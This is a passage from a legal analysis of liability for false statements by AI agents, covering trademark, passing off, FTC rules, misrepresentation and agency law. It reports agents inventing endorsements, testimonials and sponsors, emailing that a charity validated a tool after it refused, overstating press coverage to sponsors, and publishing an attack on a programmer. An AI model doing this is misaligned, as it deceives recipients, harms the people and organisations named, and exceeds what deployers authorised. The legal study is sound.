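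In a brief asking the court to dismiss the trademark claims, Perplexity (2026) points out that neither example involves the name "The New York Times". It also argues that the Cohere case is different because the Times has not alleged that Perplexity uses any of the names in its own advertising. It invokes nominative fair use, the defence that lets a business use someone else's name to refer to them. Perplexity says this defence requires that the name be necessary for identification, that the defendant use no more of it than necessary, and that the use not suggest sponsorship or endorsement. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports a similar reply from Perplexity, that readers do not infer an affiliation from a citation.

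That defence is reasonable for an accurate citation, but a claim of a relationship fails its last condition, because a statement like "Firm X recommends our software" is meant to suggest endorsement. McMahon rejected the comparable argument from Cohere, reasoning that nobody may put the Chanel name on other companies' handbags and then claim to be merely identifying them.

Perplexity might have a better defence in the Wirecutter example. The false association claim concerns approval of the defendant's own goods or services, and Perplexity was apparently not selling the product that Wirecutter had supposedly praised. The Times therefore has to argue that readers thought Wirecutter had approved Perplexity's answer. A deployer whose agent invents praise for the deployer's own software could not use this defence.

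In the latest reported step, in May 2026, the publishers asked the judge to reject Perplexity's motion. They argued that the company cannot blame users for what its own system produces, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

#### The other suits and the law of famous names

Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order* records that Dow Jones and the publisher of the New York Post also sued Perplexity for false association. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) explains that her August 2025 ruling kept the case in New York. The ruling dealt with jurisdiction and venue, so it does not indicate whether invented text infringes a trademark.

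Reed Smith's *Citation frustration* describes a suit that Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster brought against Perplexity over incorrect citations that appear beside the publishers' logos. In November 2025 Perplexity asked the judge to trim the copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). The publishers sued OpenAI six months after suing Perplexity. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains that the false association claim does not depend on copying, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had a licence for all its training data. The law firm adds that a business that shows AI output to its customers could share liability for false attributions in it.

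Several of these suits also allege dilution. Dilution law protects a famous name from uses that make it less distinctive or harm its reputation, even if nobody is confused. The standard for fame is high, because the general American public must recognise the name. In December 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed the publisher Ziff Davis to continue its dilution claim against OpenAI over Mashable, but dismissed its claims over six other names, including CNET and IGN. Their websites had millions of visitors, but Ziff Davis had not adequately alleged that the trademarks themselves were famous.

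*Journalistic Implications of AI*, a student law review article, recounts that a judge had earlier refused to dismiss trademark dilution claims in the New York Times litigation against OpenAI. In early November 2026, the case was still awaiting a ruling on copyright fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). That ruling will not settle whether invented text infringes a trademark.

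A dilution claim would seldom help the victim of an AI agent's false statement, because it protects only household names, and few dental suppliers or charities are that well known. A claimant who wants money must also prove wilful intent.

### A person's name and the right of publicity

In most American states, individuals can also sue under the right of publicity when somebody uses their name, likeness or other signs of identity for commercial gain without permission. California's statute applies only to knowing use, so a claimant would have difficulty if the deployer never read the advertisement, but the state's judge-made right of publicity doesn't require knowledge. New York requires written consent for advertising uses, and knowledge matters there only for punitive damages.

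Organisations generally cannot use this right, but the people who work for them can. One of Sonnet 4.5's emails claimed that Heifer's Senior Director had tested the tool. The director might have a claim if readers could identify them, even though the email was flattering. Sonnet 3.7 invented the teachers in its testimonials, so no one has such a claim over them. If it had used a real teacher's name, that teacher could object to the advertising use without showing that the testimonial was offensive or damaging.

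Celebrities can also bring a false association claim. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the singer Tom Waits won after a snack company used an imitation of his voice in a radio advertisement. An unknown person would find such a claim harder to win, since consumers cannot be confused about whether someone they have never heard of approves of a product.

### Passing off in England

English law has no general right of publicity. People and businesses rely mainly on passing off, a judge-made claim with three elements. The claimant must have goodwill, which is the power of a name to attract customers. The defendant must have made a misrepresentation that is likely to deceive the public. The misrepresentation must damage the goodwill or be likely to. The defendant does not have to know it was false.

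*Irvine v Talksport* (2002) shows how passing off applies to a false endorsement. A radio station edited a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone so that he appeared to be holding a radio with the station's name on it. It sent the photograph in a brochure to about a thousand potential advertisers. Irvine won, and the Court of Appeal later set his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. This measure helps claimants who can't show that they lost customers. The case also shows that a mailing of moderate size can be enough for liability.

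Charities have goodwill too, because donors respond to their names. In *British Diabetic Association v Diabetic Society* (1995), one charity used a passing-off claim to stop another from using a confusingly similar name.

A claim of a vaguer connection may not be enough for liability. In *Harrods v Harrodian School* (1996), the Court of Appeal rejected the department store's claim against a private school called The Harrodian School, which occupied a former club for Harrods staff. Lord Justice Millett explained that the public must believe the claimant has made itself responsible for the quality of the defendant's goods or services. The agent's exact words therefore matter. "Firm X recommends our software" suggests that Firm X has checked the product, but "Firm X is sponsoring our conference" may suggest only that it helped pay for the event. The American statute expressly covers sponsorship,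 so the sponsorship claim could infringe Firm X's rights in New York but not in London.

### Rules that regulators enforce

Regulators can act even when the organisation named in a false endorsement stays silent or does not exist. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so Heifer and Firm X cannot sue under it.

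The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements. They are guidance, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and an advertiser may not distort its meaning by rewording it. Rewording a refusal as "valuable" is an extreme distortion. Since 2023 the Guides have also covered endorsers who only appear to exist.

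In 2024 the FTC added a binding rule on fake reviews and testimonials. It prohibits a business from creating a testimonial that misrepresents whether the person giving it exists or has used the product. A business that spreads a false testimonial about its own products breaks the rule if it "knew or should have known" that the testimonial was false. This standard covers carelessness as well as knowledge, so a deployer that gives an agent no real customer quotes and never reads its emails would struggle to claim that it had no reason to know. Civil penalties are harder to obtain, because the FTC must show that the business knew, or that the circumstances implied it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct.

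The rule covers testimonials from consumers and celebrities. It probably does not cover a claim like "Firm X is our partner", so the FTC would have to treat that as ordinary deception.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists practices that are always unfair. One entry prohibits a business from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised it or its product. A regulator does not have to show that the claim influenced anyone. Another entry prohibits false consumer reviews and endorsements. The United Kingdom has equivalent entries in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025.

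| Rule | Whom it protects | Knowledge needed for a violation | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5, United States | Consumers, including small businesses as customers | None | An order to stop |
| 2024 rule on reviews, United States | Readers of consumer reviews and testimonials | None for creating a fake testimonial; "should have known" for spreading one | More than $50,000 per knowing violation |
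| Blacklist, European Union | Consumers only | None | Fines that depend on the country |
| Blacklist, United Kingdom | Consumers only | None | Fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is more |

The best-known American enforcement case about AI-written endorsements was against Rytr, which sold a writing tool. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Announces Five Cases Involving Deceptive AI Practices* (2024), the FTC alleged that Rytr's users had posted tens of thousands of potentially false reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

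The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025 under Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case as a commissioner and had since become chairman. It found that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. This reversal concerned the company that sold the tool. The 2024 rule remained in force for businesses that create or spread fake testimonials, and in the same month the FTC warned ten unnamed companies that they might be breaking it. Rytr's customers had asked for the text they received, so the case offers little guidance on testimonials that an agent invents without being asked.

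### Three invented endorsements compared

#### Heifer and the free tool

The Heifer emails would give the charity a plausible false association claim. The phrase "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" uses the charity's exact name and describes an approval it had refused. The tool was free, but that may not defeat the claim. In *United We Stand America* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a political group provided "services" under the Lanham Act even though it sold nothing, and an online benefits checker looks more like a service than political organising does.

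A bigger difficulty is that only a few dozen messages from the charity and puzzle-game campaigns combined reached anyone, and many readers worked for charities that could ask Heifer directly. A court might find confusion likely among those readers but see little harm. An order to stop would also have limited value, since the organisers had already told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

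False advertising law fits these emails poorly. Nobody was trying to sell the tool, so the emails are hard to describe as commercial promotion. Under *Coastal Abstract*, a few dozen messages might count as advertising if very few organisations could use such a tool, but many charities help people claim benefits and so could use it. The most natural claimant would be the maker of a rival tool that lost users because of the emails, and nobody has reported such a loss.

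The puzzle game's invented testimonials from teachers resemble those the FTC's 2024 rule prohibits. But the rule applies to businesses that sell products or services, so it may not cover a free game from an experiment. A start-up that sold subscriptions to the game could not use that defence.

#### Grok's "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors"

Whether anybody could sue over one of Grok's invented sponsors depends on the sponsor. If Grok announced on air that xAI sponsored its station, it would be misrepresenting another company's sponsorship of a commercial activity, a type of misrepresentation that the Lanham Act expressly mentions. Listeners might well believe the claim because xAI developed Grok, but that also means xAI would be in the odd position of suing over its own model's statements.

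No cryptocurrency company could show that listeners would connect the phrase "crypto sponsors" with it in particular, so nobody has a claim for false association or passing off. A competing station could try a false advertising claim if it lost advertisers who wanted to join the supposed sponsors, but it would have to prove that this was why they left. The FTC would not need a named victim and could act if the invented sponsors misled paying customers, such as a small business that bought airtime because it thought larger firms had already done so.

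All of this assumes that the claims reached somebody outside the station.

#### A sales agent with 10,000 prospects

Suppose the owner of the appointment company gives the agent a list of 10,000 dental clinics in several countries. The agent sends them all this email: "Firm X has tested our software and recommends it to every clinic." It also quotes a satisfied dentist whom it has invented.

In the United States, Firm X would have a strong false association claim, because the emails use its name to sell a product it never approved. It would not have to prove that the owner knew about the sentence. A competing software company could also sue for false advertising. Any court would consider an email to 10,000 prospects an organised campaign, and clinics might well choose software because a well-known equipment maker had tested it. The competitor would have difficulty showing that it lost sales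 because of this claim rather than a lower price. Statements from former customers would help, as they might in Wolf River's defamation case.

The 2024 rule applies to the quotation from the dentist. If a judge treated every email as a separate violation and found that the company had the necessary knowledge, the maximum penalty would exceed $500 million. A judge would be unlikely to impose that on a small company, because the statute requires the court to consider the defendant's culpability and ability to pay. But because penalties could be counted per email, the same invented sentence carries much more risk in a mass mailing than in a single email.

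In England, Firm X could sue for passing off and claim the fee it would have charged for a real recommendation. The blacklists would not apply to the emails to European or British clinics, since a dental clinic buying software is not a consumer. The rules on misleading advertising between businesses would apply instead, and under those a regulator must consider whether the claim was likely to influence the clinics. If the agent had written to patients, the false endorsement would be unlawful in the EU and the UK whether or not anyone was likely to act on it.

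## Misleading the people who rely on the claim

A clinic that signs a two-year contract because it believes the claim "Firm X is our partner" may lose money, but *Lexmark* prevents disappointed customers from suing for false advertising. The clinic would have to sue for misrepresentation instead.

Firm X can't bring this claim, because it knew there was no partnership and did not act on the email. *Fraud and Misrepresentation*, an American legal text, explains that fraud claims protect people who entered a transaction because of a false statement. Similarly, in English law, even a deliberate lie gives no claim to someone whose behaviour it did not affect, as Hall Ellis' *Civil Fraud Dishonesty* points out. Heifer never believed that it had adopted the benefits tool, so it has no claim either. A charity that paid staff to set up the tool because it thought Heifer had vetted it would be a better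 claimant.

### Fraud, carelessness and the burden of proof

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute (ALI). Under section 525, a claimant in fraud must prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact, opinion, intention or law;
- the defendant did so fraudulently, and in order to make the claimant act;
- the claimant justifiably relied on the statement;
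- the claimant lost money as a result.

Under section 526, a speaker acts fraudulently if they know that what they say is false or that they lack the basis they claim to have. Under section 552, people who supply false information for others to use in business are liable if they did not take reasonable care and someone justifiably relied on the information. Section 552 applies when they supply the information in the course of their own business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* updates these rules, but many decisions rest on the older text.

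Liability for carelessness extends only to a limited group. In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), reproduced in the teaching materials *Economic Harm*, an investor paid $16 million in cash and $18 million in its own stock for about 35 per cent of a company that later went bankrupt. The investor said it had relied on KPMG's audit. The highest court in Massachusetts held that KPMG owed the investor no duty, because KPMG had prepared the audit without knowing that this investor, or any group it belonged to, would use it for such a purchase. A clinic that receives a sales agent's email has a much stronger claim, because the email's purpose is to influence what the clinic buys, but one that hears about the supposed partnership from a colleague months later probably has no claim.

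In England, *Derry v Peek* (1889) defines fraud, which English lawyers call deceit. The directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, although it still needed official consent and never fully got it. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud because they honestly believed what they wrote. A claimant must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true.

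*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) established that carelessness could be enough for liability. An advertising agency relied on a bank's favourable reference for a client and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract between them. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A deployer could put a similar disclaimer in an AI agent's emails, but English courts can now disregard an unreasonable one.

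The Misrepresentation Act 1967 is more useful to a claimant who made a contract with the party responsible for the statement. Under section 2(1), the other party must prove that it believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to believe it, until the contract was made, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A deployer who never read the email will struggle to prove this. The owner of the appointment company is in an even worse position, because they knew all along that Firm X was not a partner.

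### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's misrepresentation was about a refund of less than $1,000. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced rate within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

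In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

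Rivers also found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed to the page with the correct information, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award appears to be $10 too low. Rivers's measure of the loss is also odd. Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. But the award gave Moffatt the discount they would have had if the chatbot had been right. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal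 scholars, described the tribunal's ruling as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

The decision did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes, and courts do not have to follow it. It also reveals little about how the law treats language models, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

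Lawyers have nevertheless used *Moffatt* to support much broader claims about AI agents. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) warns Canadian companies about agents that defame people, but *Moffatt* is the only chatbot decision it cites. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt* alongside *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. *Mobley* is about discrimination in hiring, so it does not test Rivers's decision about careless statements.

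### When the statement is about someone else

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy. The airline had written the policy and could easily have checked the chatbot's answer against it. An agent that writes about Firm X or the Guardian describes an organisation that the agent's deployer does not control.

Rivers's answer to the separate-entity argument applies whatever the statement is about, because a chatbot is not a legal person whether it is discussing fares or a newspaper. Reingold and colleagues think a court could extend this reasoning to defamation, where the statement is always about somebody else. The duty of care should also extend to a clinic negotiating with the deployer, because Rivers based that duty on the commercial relationship between the parties.

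Carelessness depends more on the particular claim. The deployer knows whether "Firm X is our partner" is true, just as Air Canada knew its fares, because the claim is partly about the deployer's own affairs. But a careful seller could wrongly believe that Firm X has stopped making dental chairs. The clinic could also ask Firm X about either claim. Rivers excused Moffatt from comparing two pages of the same website, but a court might expect a business to phone an independent company before signing a two-year contract.

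### Gaskell's emails to sponsors

English law would probably apply to Gaskell's emails, since the event was in Manchester. Whether Gaskell misrepresented the Guardian's interest depends on what exactly it told the sponsors:

- "The Guardian has agreed to cover the event" would be a false statement of fact if nobody at the newspaper had agreed.
- "A Guardian journalist has been in touch" would be true, but a misleading half-truth if the email used it to suggest promised coverage.
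- "The Guardian will cover the event" would be a prediction. A wrong prediction is not a misrepresentation in itself, but it can imply that the speaker has good grounds for it.

In *Smith v Land and House Property* (1884), a seller had described a hotel's tenant as "most desirable" when the tenant was behind with the rent. The Court of Appeal held that the seller had implied that it knew facts that justified the description. Gaskell's only known grounds were a reporter's messages.

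The statement "There is press interest" might be too vague to support a legal claim. *Fraud and Misrepresentation* notes that American law generally protects sales talk, or "puffing". A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024), defines a fact as something whose truth or falsity can be determined with certainty. Anyone could check whether the Guardian had agreed to send a reporter, but press interest is a matter of degree.

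The Guardian did publish an article about the party. *AI Agents Lied to Sponsors and That's the Point*, a commentary on the event, lists that article as its main source. A court would judge Gaskell's statement by the facts when the sponsor agreed to pay, so the article would not make an earlier false statement true. But it would leave a sponsor with little loss to claim.

#### Relying on a sender that says it is an AI

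Gaskell identified itself as an AI agent when it pitched the event to a journalist, according to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*. The event's website also described Gaskell as an AI agent. The commentary assumes that recipients had no reason to know that a machine had written to them, so some sponsors may not have known.

Knowing that a claim came from an AI agent would not necessarily make reliance on it unreasonable. In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. A reader who sees the words "AI agent" learns that errors are possible, but not which sentence is wrong. Semafor reports that three humans oversaw Gaskell's team of agents, and a sponsor who knew this could assume that one of those people checked important claims. But Moffatt was asking an established airline about its own fares.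 A company that gets an unsolicited email from an unfamiliar AI about a newspaper's plans has more reason to be careful.

How careful the sponsor must be depends on the legal claim. In England, a fraudster remains liable even if the victim could have discovered the truth. The Restatement takes a similar approach, giving the example of a land buyer who could have uncovered a lie by crossing the street to check the public register. Courts expect more care in negligence cases and may reduce the damages awarded to a sponsor that ignored obvious reasons for doubt.

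Loss is the weakest part of any real legal claim against Gaskell's deployers. OpenClaw Manchester listed three sponsors but not what they had contributed or why. If a company joined to meet people who use AI agents, it lost nothing because of the statement about the Guardian.

### A sponsor that pays £5,000

Suppose Gaskell emails a software company that the Guardian has confirmed it will cover the event. The company pays £5,000 to display its logo there and replies that the promised coverage persuaded it. The Guardian had not confirmed this and publishes nothing about the event. About 50 people attend, as the commentary says they did at the real event. Suppose also that the law treats the email as the deployer's own statement.

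If the company discovers the truth before the event, it can usually cancel the contract and recover the whole £5,000, even if the deployer was blameless. Cancelling is harder after the event, because the company has already had the benefit of displaying its logo. It would then claim damages instead. If sponsoring an event without press coverage was worth £1,500, and the company spent £400 on a banner it can't reuse, its loss is £5,000 − £1,500 + £400 = £3,900.

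| Claim | What the sponsor must prove about fault | Likely damages |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation Act, England | Nothing, but the deployer can escape by proving a reasonable belief | £3,900 |
| Negligence, England | A duty of care and carelessness | £3,900, less any reduction for the sponsor's own carelessness |
| Deceit, England | Knowledge or recklessness | £3,900 |
| Fraud, under the Restatement | Knowledge or recklessness | Up to £6,500 |

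The American figure is higher because a fraud claimant under the Restatement can ask for what the bargain would have been worth if the statement had been true. If coverage would have made the sponsorship worth £8,000, the difference from £1,500 is £6,500. The banner adds nothing to that sum, because the company would have bought it anyway. In England the company could get the same amount only if the deployer had promised coverage as a term of the contract.

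The Misrepresentation Act is the company's best option because the company would not need to prove what anybody knew. If the company had given the £5,000 as a gift, there would be no contract, so it would have to prove carelessness or fraud.

### Whether an agent's memory can prove fraud

Suppose Gaskell's memory file also contained the line "Guardian reporter curious, no commitment to an article". A human employee who read that line and then told sponsors that coverage was confirmed would be lying, and the employer would generally be liable. Fraud would also prevent the deployer from relying on a disclaimer.

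Opus 4.1's notes recorded Heifer's refusal when it wrote the false emails, but that does not prove the model took the refusal into account. Even with better evidence about the model, the sponsor would still have to identify a person who was dishonest, because English law is unlikely to hold the deployer vicariously liable for software.

It could argue that the deployer knows what is in the file because the file belongs to the deployer. *Armstrong v Strain* (1952) is a serious obstacle to that argument in England. An estate agent praised a bungalow without knowing about its history of subsidence, while the owner knew about the subsidence but not what the estate agent was saying. The Court of Appeal found no fraud, because it would not combine one person's knowledge with another person's innocent statement. A deployer who has never opened the memory file knows even less than that owner did.

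A Singapore court took another approach to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the program's owner knew that the buyers were making a mistake. It examined what the programmer had known, because the program did only what he had written. This approach works poorly for a language model, because nobody writes its sentences in advance. The trial judge had expressly left open how courts should treat an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

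Fraud therefore depends on what the deployer knew or suspected. A deployer who does not suspect that the agent invents claims is careless at most. One who has read several invented claims and keeps the agent running because sponsors are replying may no longer care whether the emails are true, which is recklessness under *Derry v Peek*. *Appraisers, Experts and Other Professionals Can be Held Liable for Fraud* (Meyer, Suozzi, English & Klein, 2025) explains that New York courts also allow fraud claims over professional opinions with "flimsy grounds". A deployer who promises press coverage based only on one reporter's questions could face a similar argument, but only if the deployer knew how weak that basis was.

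Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, harm from agents that exceed their instructions is something a deployer "knows or ought to know" about. Reports about other people's agents make carelessness easier to prove, but a claim in deceit can't succeed just because the deployer ought to have known.

The memory file is still useful evidence. In a negligence claim, the sponsor could point out that the correct fact was stored in the same system that sent the false email, so a simple comparison could have caught the error. The deployer can also read the file at any time. If logs showed that the deployer opened the note about the Guardian and then let the agent keep promising coverage, the sponsor would have evidence that a person knew the truth.

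## The responsibility of the person or firm that runs the agent

Even if no person knew that an agent's claim was false, the deployer is the obvious defendant, because it chose the goal and gave the agent an account to write from. A claimant can try to hold the deployer liable in three ways. A court might treat the agent's words as the deployer's own, which lawyers call attribution. It might find that the deployer was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Or it might hold the deployer vicariously liable, as an employer can be for an employee's acts, even if the deployer was careful.

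No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a deployer is liable for a public claim made by an agent working on its own. *Moffatt* and Starbuck's case both concern chatbots that answered questions. The Hamburg order about Grok probably comes closest, but Grok was replying to a user and its developer ran the account.

The three approaches can give different results. Suppose the owner of the appointment company reads a sample of the agent's emails every day and runs software that blocks most claims about other firms. The agent still sends a clinic an email saying that Firm X defrauds dentists. A negligence claim would probably fail, because the owner took reasonable care. Vicarious liability would not depend on the owner's care. Attribution would make the owner the publisher of the email, but Firm X would still have to prove fault wherever defamation law requires it.

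### Treating the agent's words as the deployer's own

A company clearly publishes the advertisements that its scheduling software posts. An agent is a harder case because the deployer did not choose the words. American defamation law requires that the publication be intentional or result from a negligent act. The owner intended the agent to email clinics, which may be enough. If the owner replies that they intended only sales pitches and not accusations, Firm X can argue that letting the agent send unread text was a negligent act.

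The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, bases liability in England on whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The draft had instead distinguished "primary" publishers, who create a statement, from "secondary" ones, who pass on what others have created. Liability is more likely if the person reviewed the text first or deliberately used AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business.

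A company whose agent writes its blog fits this description well. Sales emails fit it less well, since each goes to one clinic rather than to the public, but the owner has still authorised the agent to send them. MJ Rathbun's deployer was running what they called a social experiment, not a business, and says they did not read the attack. But they had told the agent to set up a website and publish on it, so a court could easily find that they authorised its posts in general. It is less clear whether that authorisation covers a post nobody expected.

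Deployers gain little legal protection by not reviewing what their agents write, because a business that uses an agent to publish is likely to count as a publisher anyway. Burges Salmon adds that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. A deployer that reviewed nothing would also have trouble defending a negligence claim.

The test in Canadian law is whether someone aided or assisted in the publication. Reingold and colleagues, who discuss the attack on Shambaugh without naming him, suggest that a deployer could meet this test by giving an agent its role and objectives, or by failing to add safeguards against defamatory output. The second suggestion goes further, because it would make a person the publisher of a statement for failing to act.

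### Why software is not an "agent" in law

The legal meaning of "agent", which covers employees and estate agents, is narrower than the technical one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one with a duty of loyalty. The principal must agree that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must consent. Software has no legal capacity to consent or to owe loyalty. An official comment in the Restatement therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, and adds that a program does not become an agent by malfunctioning.

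This rules out ordinary vicarious liability, because there is no employee whose wrong the deployer could be liable for. But the comment does little to help the deployer, because if the agent is only an instrument, its emails look more like the deployer's own.

A company remains vicariously liable for its human staff. If a marketing manager gives the agent a mailing list and carelessly turns off the approval settings, the company is liable for the manager's conduct. Burges Salmon reports that the taskforce accepts this for England too. Negligent supervision also extends to software quite easily. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that it is a form of primary liability, in which the principal is liable for its own failure to train or supervise. The claimant does not need to show that the software itself did anything legally wrong.

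#### Applying the rules by analogy

Some scholars would apply employers' liability to AI. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) proposes an analogy with *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and benefits from it. The main argument for this approach is that it treats human and software agents consistently. If a human salesperson invented a partnership with Firm X, the employer could be liable however well it had trained its staff, and it seems wrong that a company could avoid that liability by replacing the salesperson with software.

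*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they should have, but does not argue that the law already applies to them. The 2025 draft describes an apparent consensus that agency law does not apply to AI agents, but notes that the Restatement cites only one article for its position. The draft also suggests a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

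Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are also interested in agency law, but they oppose applying it directly to software and would instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. In the paper's 2025 draft, they worry that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but not a strong objection to Lior or Diamantis, who want to use the analogy to make companies pay.

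A bigger practical problem with the analogy is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, which often depends on what the employee knew or how careful they were. A court would need to set a standard of care for a language model, perhaps by asking what a reasonable salesperson would have written. If the claimant were a public figure in the United States, the court would also have to decide whether a model can know that a claim is false. The experiments with the Old Bailey prosecutor suggest that the answer could differ from one sentence to the next.

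### Laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law should cover lost customers and damaged reputations, because it is not limited to physical injury.

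The California legislature acted as a precaution when it barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and gave Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude all evidence of an AI system's behaviour. Senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allows, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

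If Firm X sues the appointment company's owner in California over the email that called the firm a fraud, the owner cannot argue that the agent did it by itself. The owner can still argue that the clinic left Firm X because of its prices, that nobody could have foreseen an accusation of fraud in a sales email, or that the developer of the agent software should share the blame because it shipped the product with approvals turned off.

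The owner cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but may have a good defence in arguing that they could not have foreseen what it would do. Much the same facts would support both arguments, so a judge might have to tell a jury to consider the agent's unpredictability on one question and ignore it on another.

Under AB 316, claimants must still prove every element of their case, as the committee's analysis stresses. A celebrity suing over an agent's post would have to prove actual malice, and the deployer could point out that no person had read the post before it was published. AB 316 does not bar this argument, because the deployer would be saying that the claimant had failed to prove fault, not that the AI was to blame. A state could not remove the actual malice requirement anyway, since it comes from the US Constitution.

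#### Utah and other places

Utah's rule is more relevant to false claims because it mentions statements. Under a section of *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Utah Code chapter amended in 2026, it is no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the act or helped with the violation. Unlike AB 316, the section does not list defences that remain available.

But Utah's rule covers far fewer cases. It applies only to violations of statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not help Firm X or Shambaugh in a defamation claim. Its definition of generative AI also covers only systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. That would include a chatbot that invents an endorsement while selling software to a patient, but probably not an agent that publishes essays about programmers.

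| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Any civil claim that AI caused a harm | Violations of certain consumer protection statutes |
| Systems covered | Artificial intelligence generally | Generative AI that simulates conversation with consumers |
| Excuse barred | The AI caused the harm autonomously | The AI made the statement, did the act or helped with it |
| Evidence expressly allowed | Causation, foreseeability, other people's fault | None listed |

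Legislators elsewhere have mostly not adopted such rules. A Missouri House bill, *HB 1769*, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood. Mishcon de Reya notes that the European Union proposed a directive on AI liability and then dropped it. The English taskforce did not propose legislation because it considers the existing law flexible enough.

### MJ Rathbun's deployer as a negligence case

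Suppose Shambaugh sues the deployer for defamation in the United States, as a private figure who has to prove carelessness. Suppose also that the posts contained false and damaging statements of fact and that, as the deployer says, nobody ordered the attack or read it beforehand.

#### Duty and foreseeability

The deployer's duty of care should be easy to establish. People who publish statements about others must normally take reasonable care to avoid damaging falsehoods, and California's general rule, which the Senate committee's analysis summarises, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care. The agent's job was to offer code to strangers who maintain scientific software, which weakens any argument that the deployer owed nothing to someone they had never heard of.

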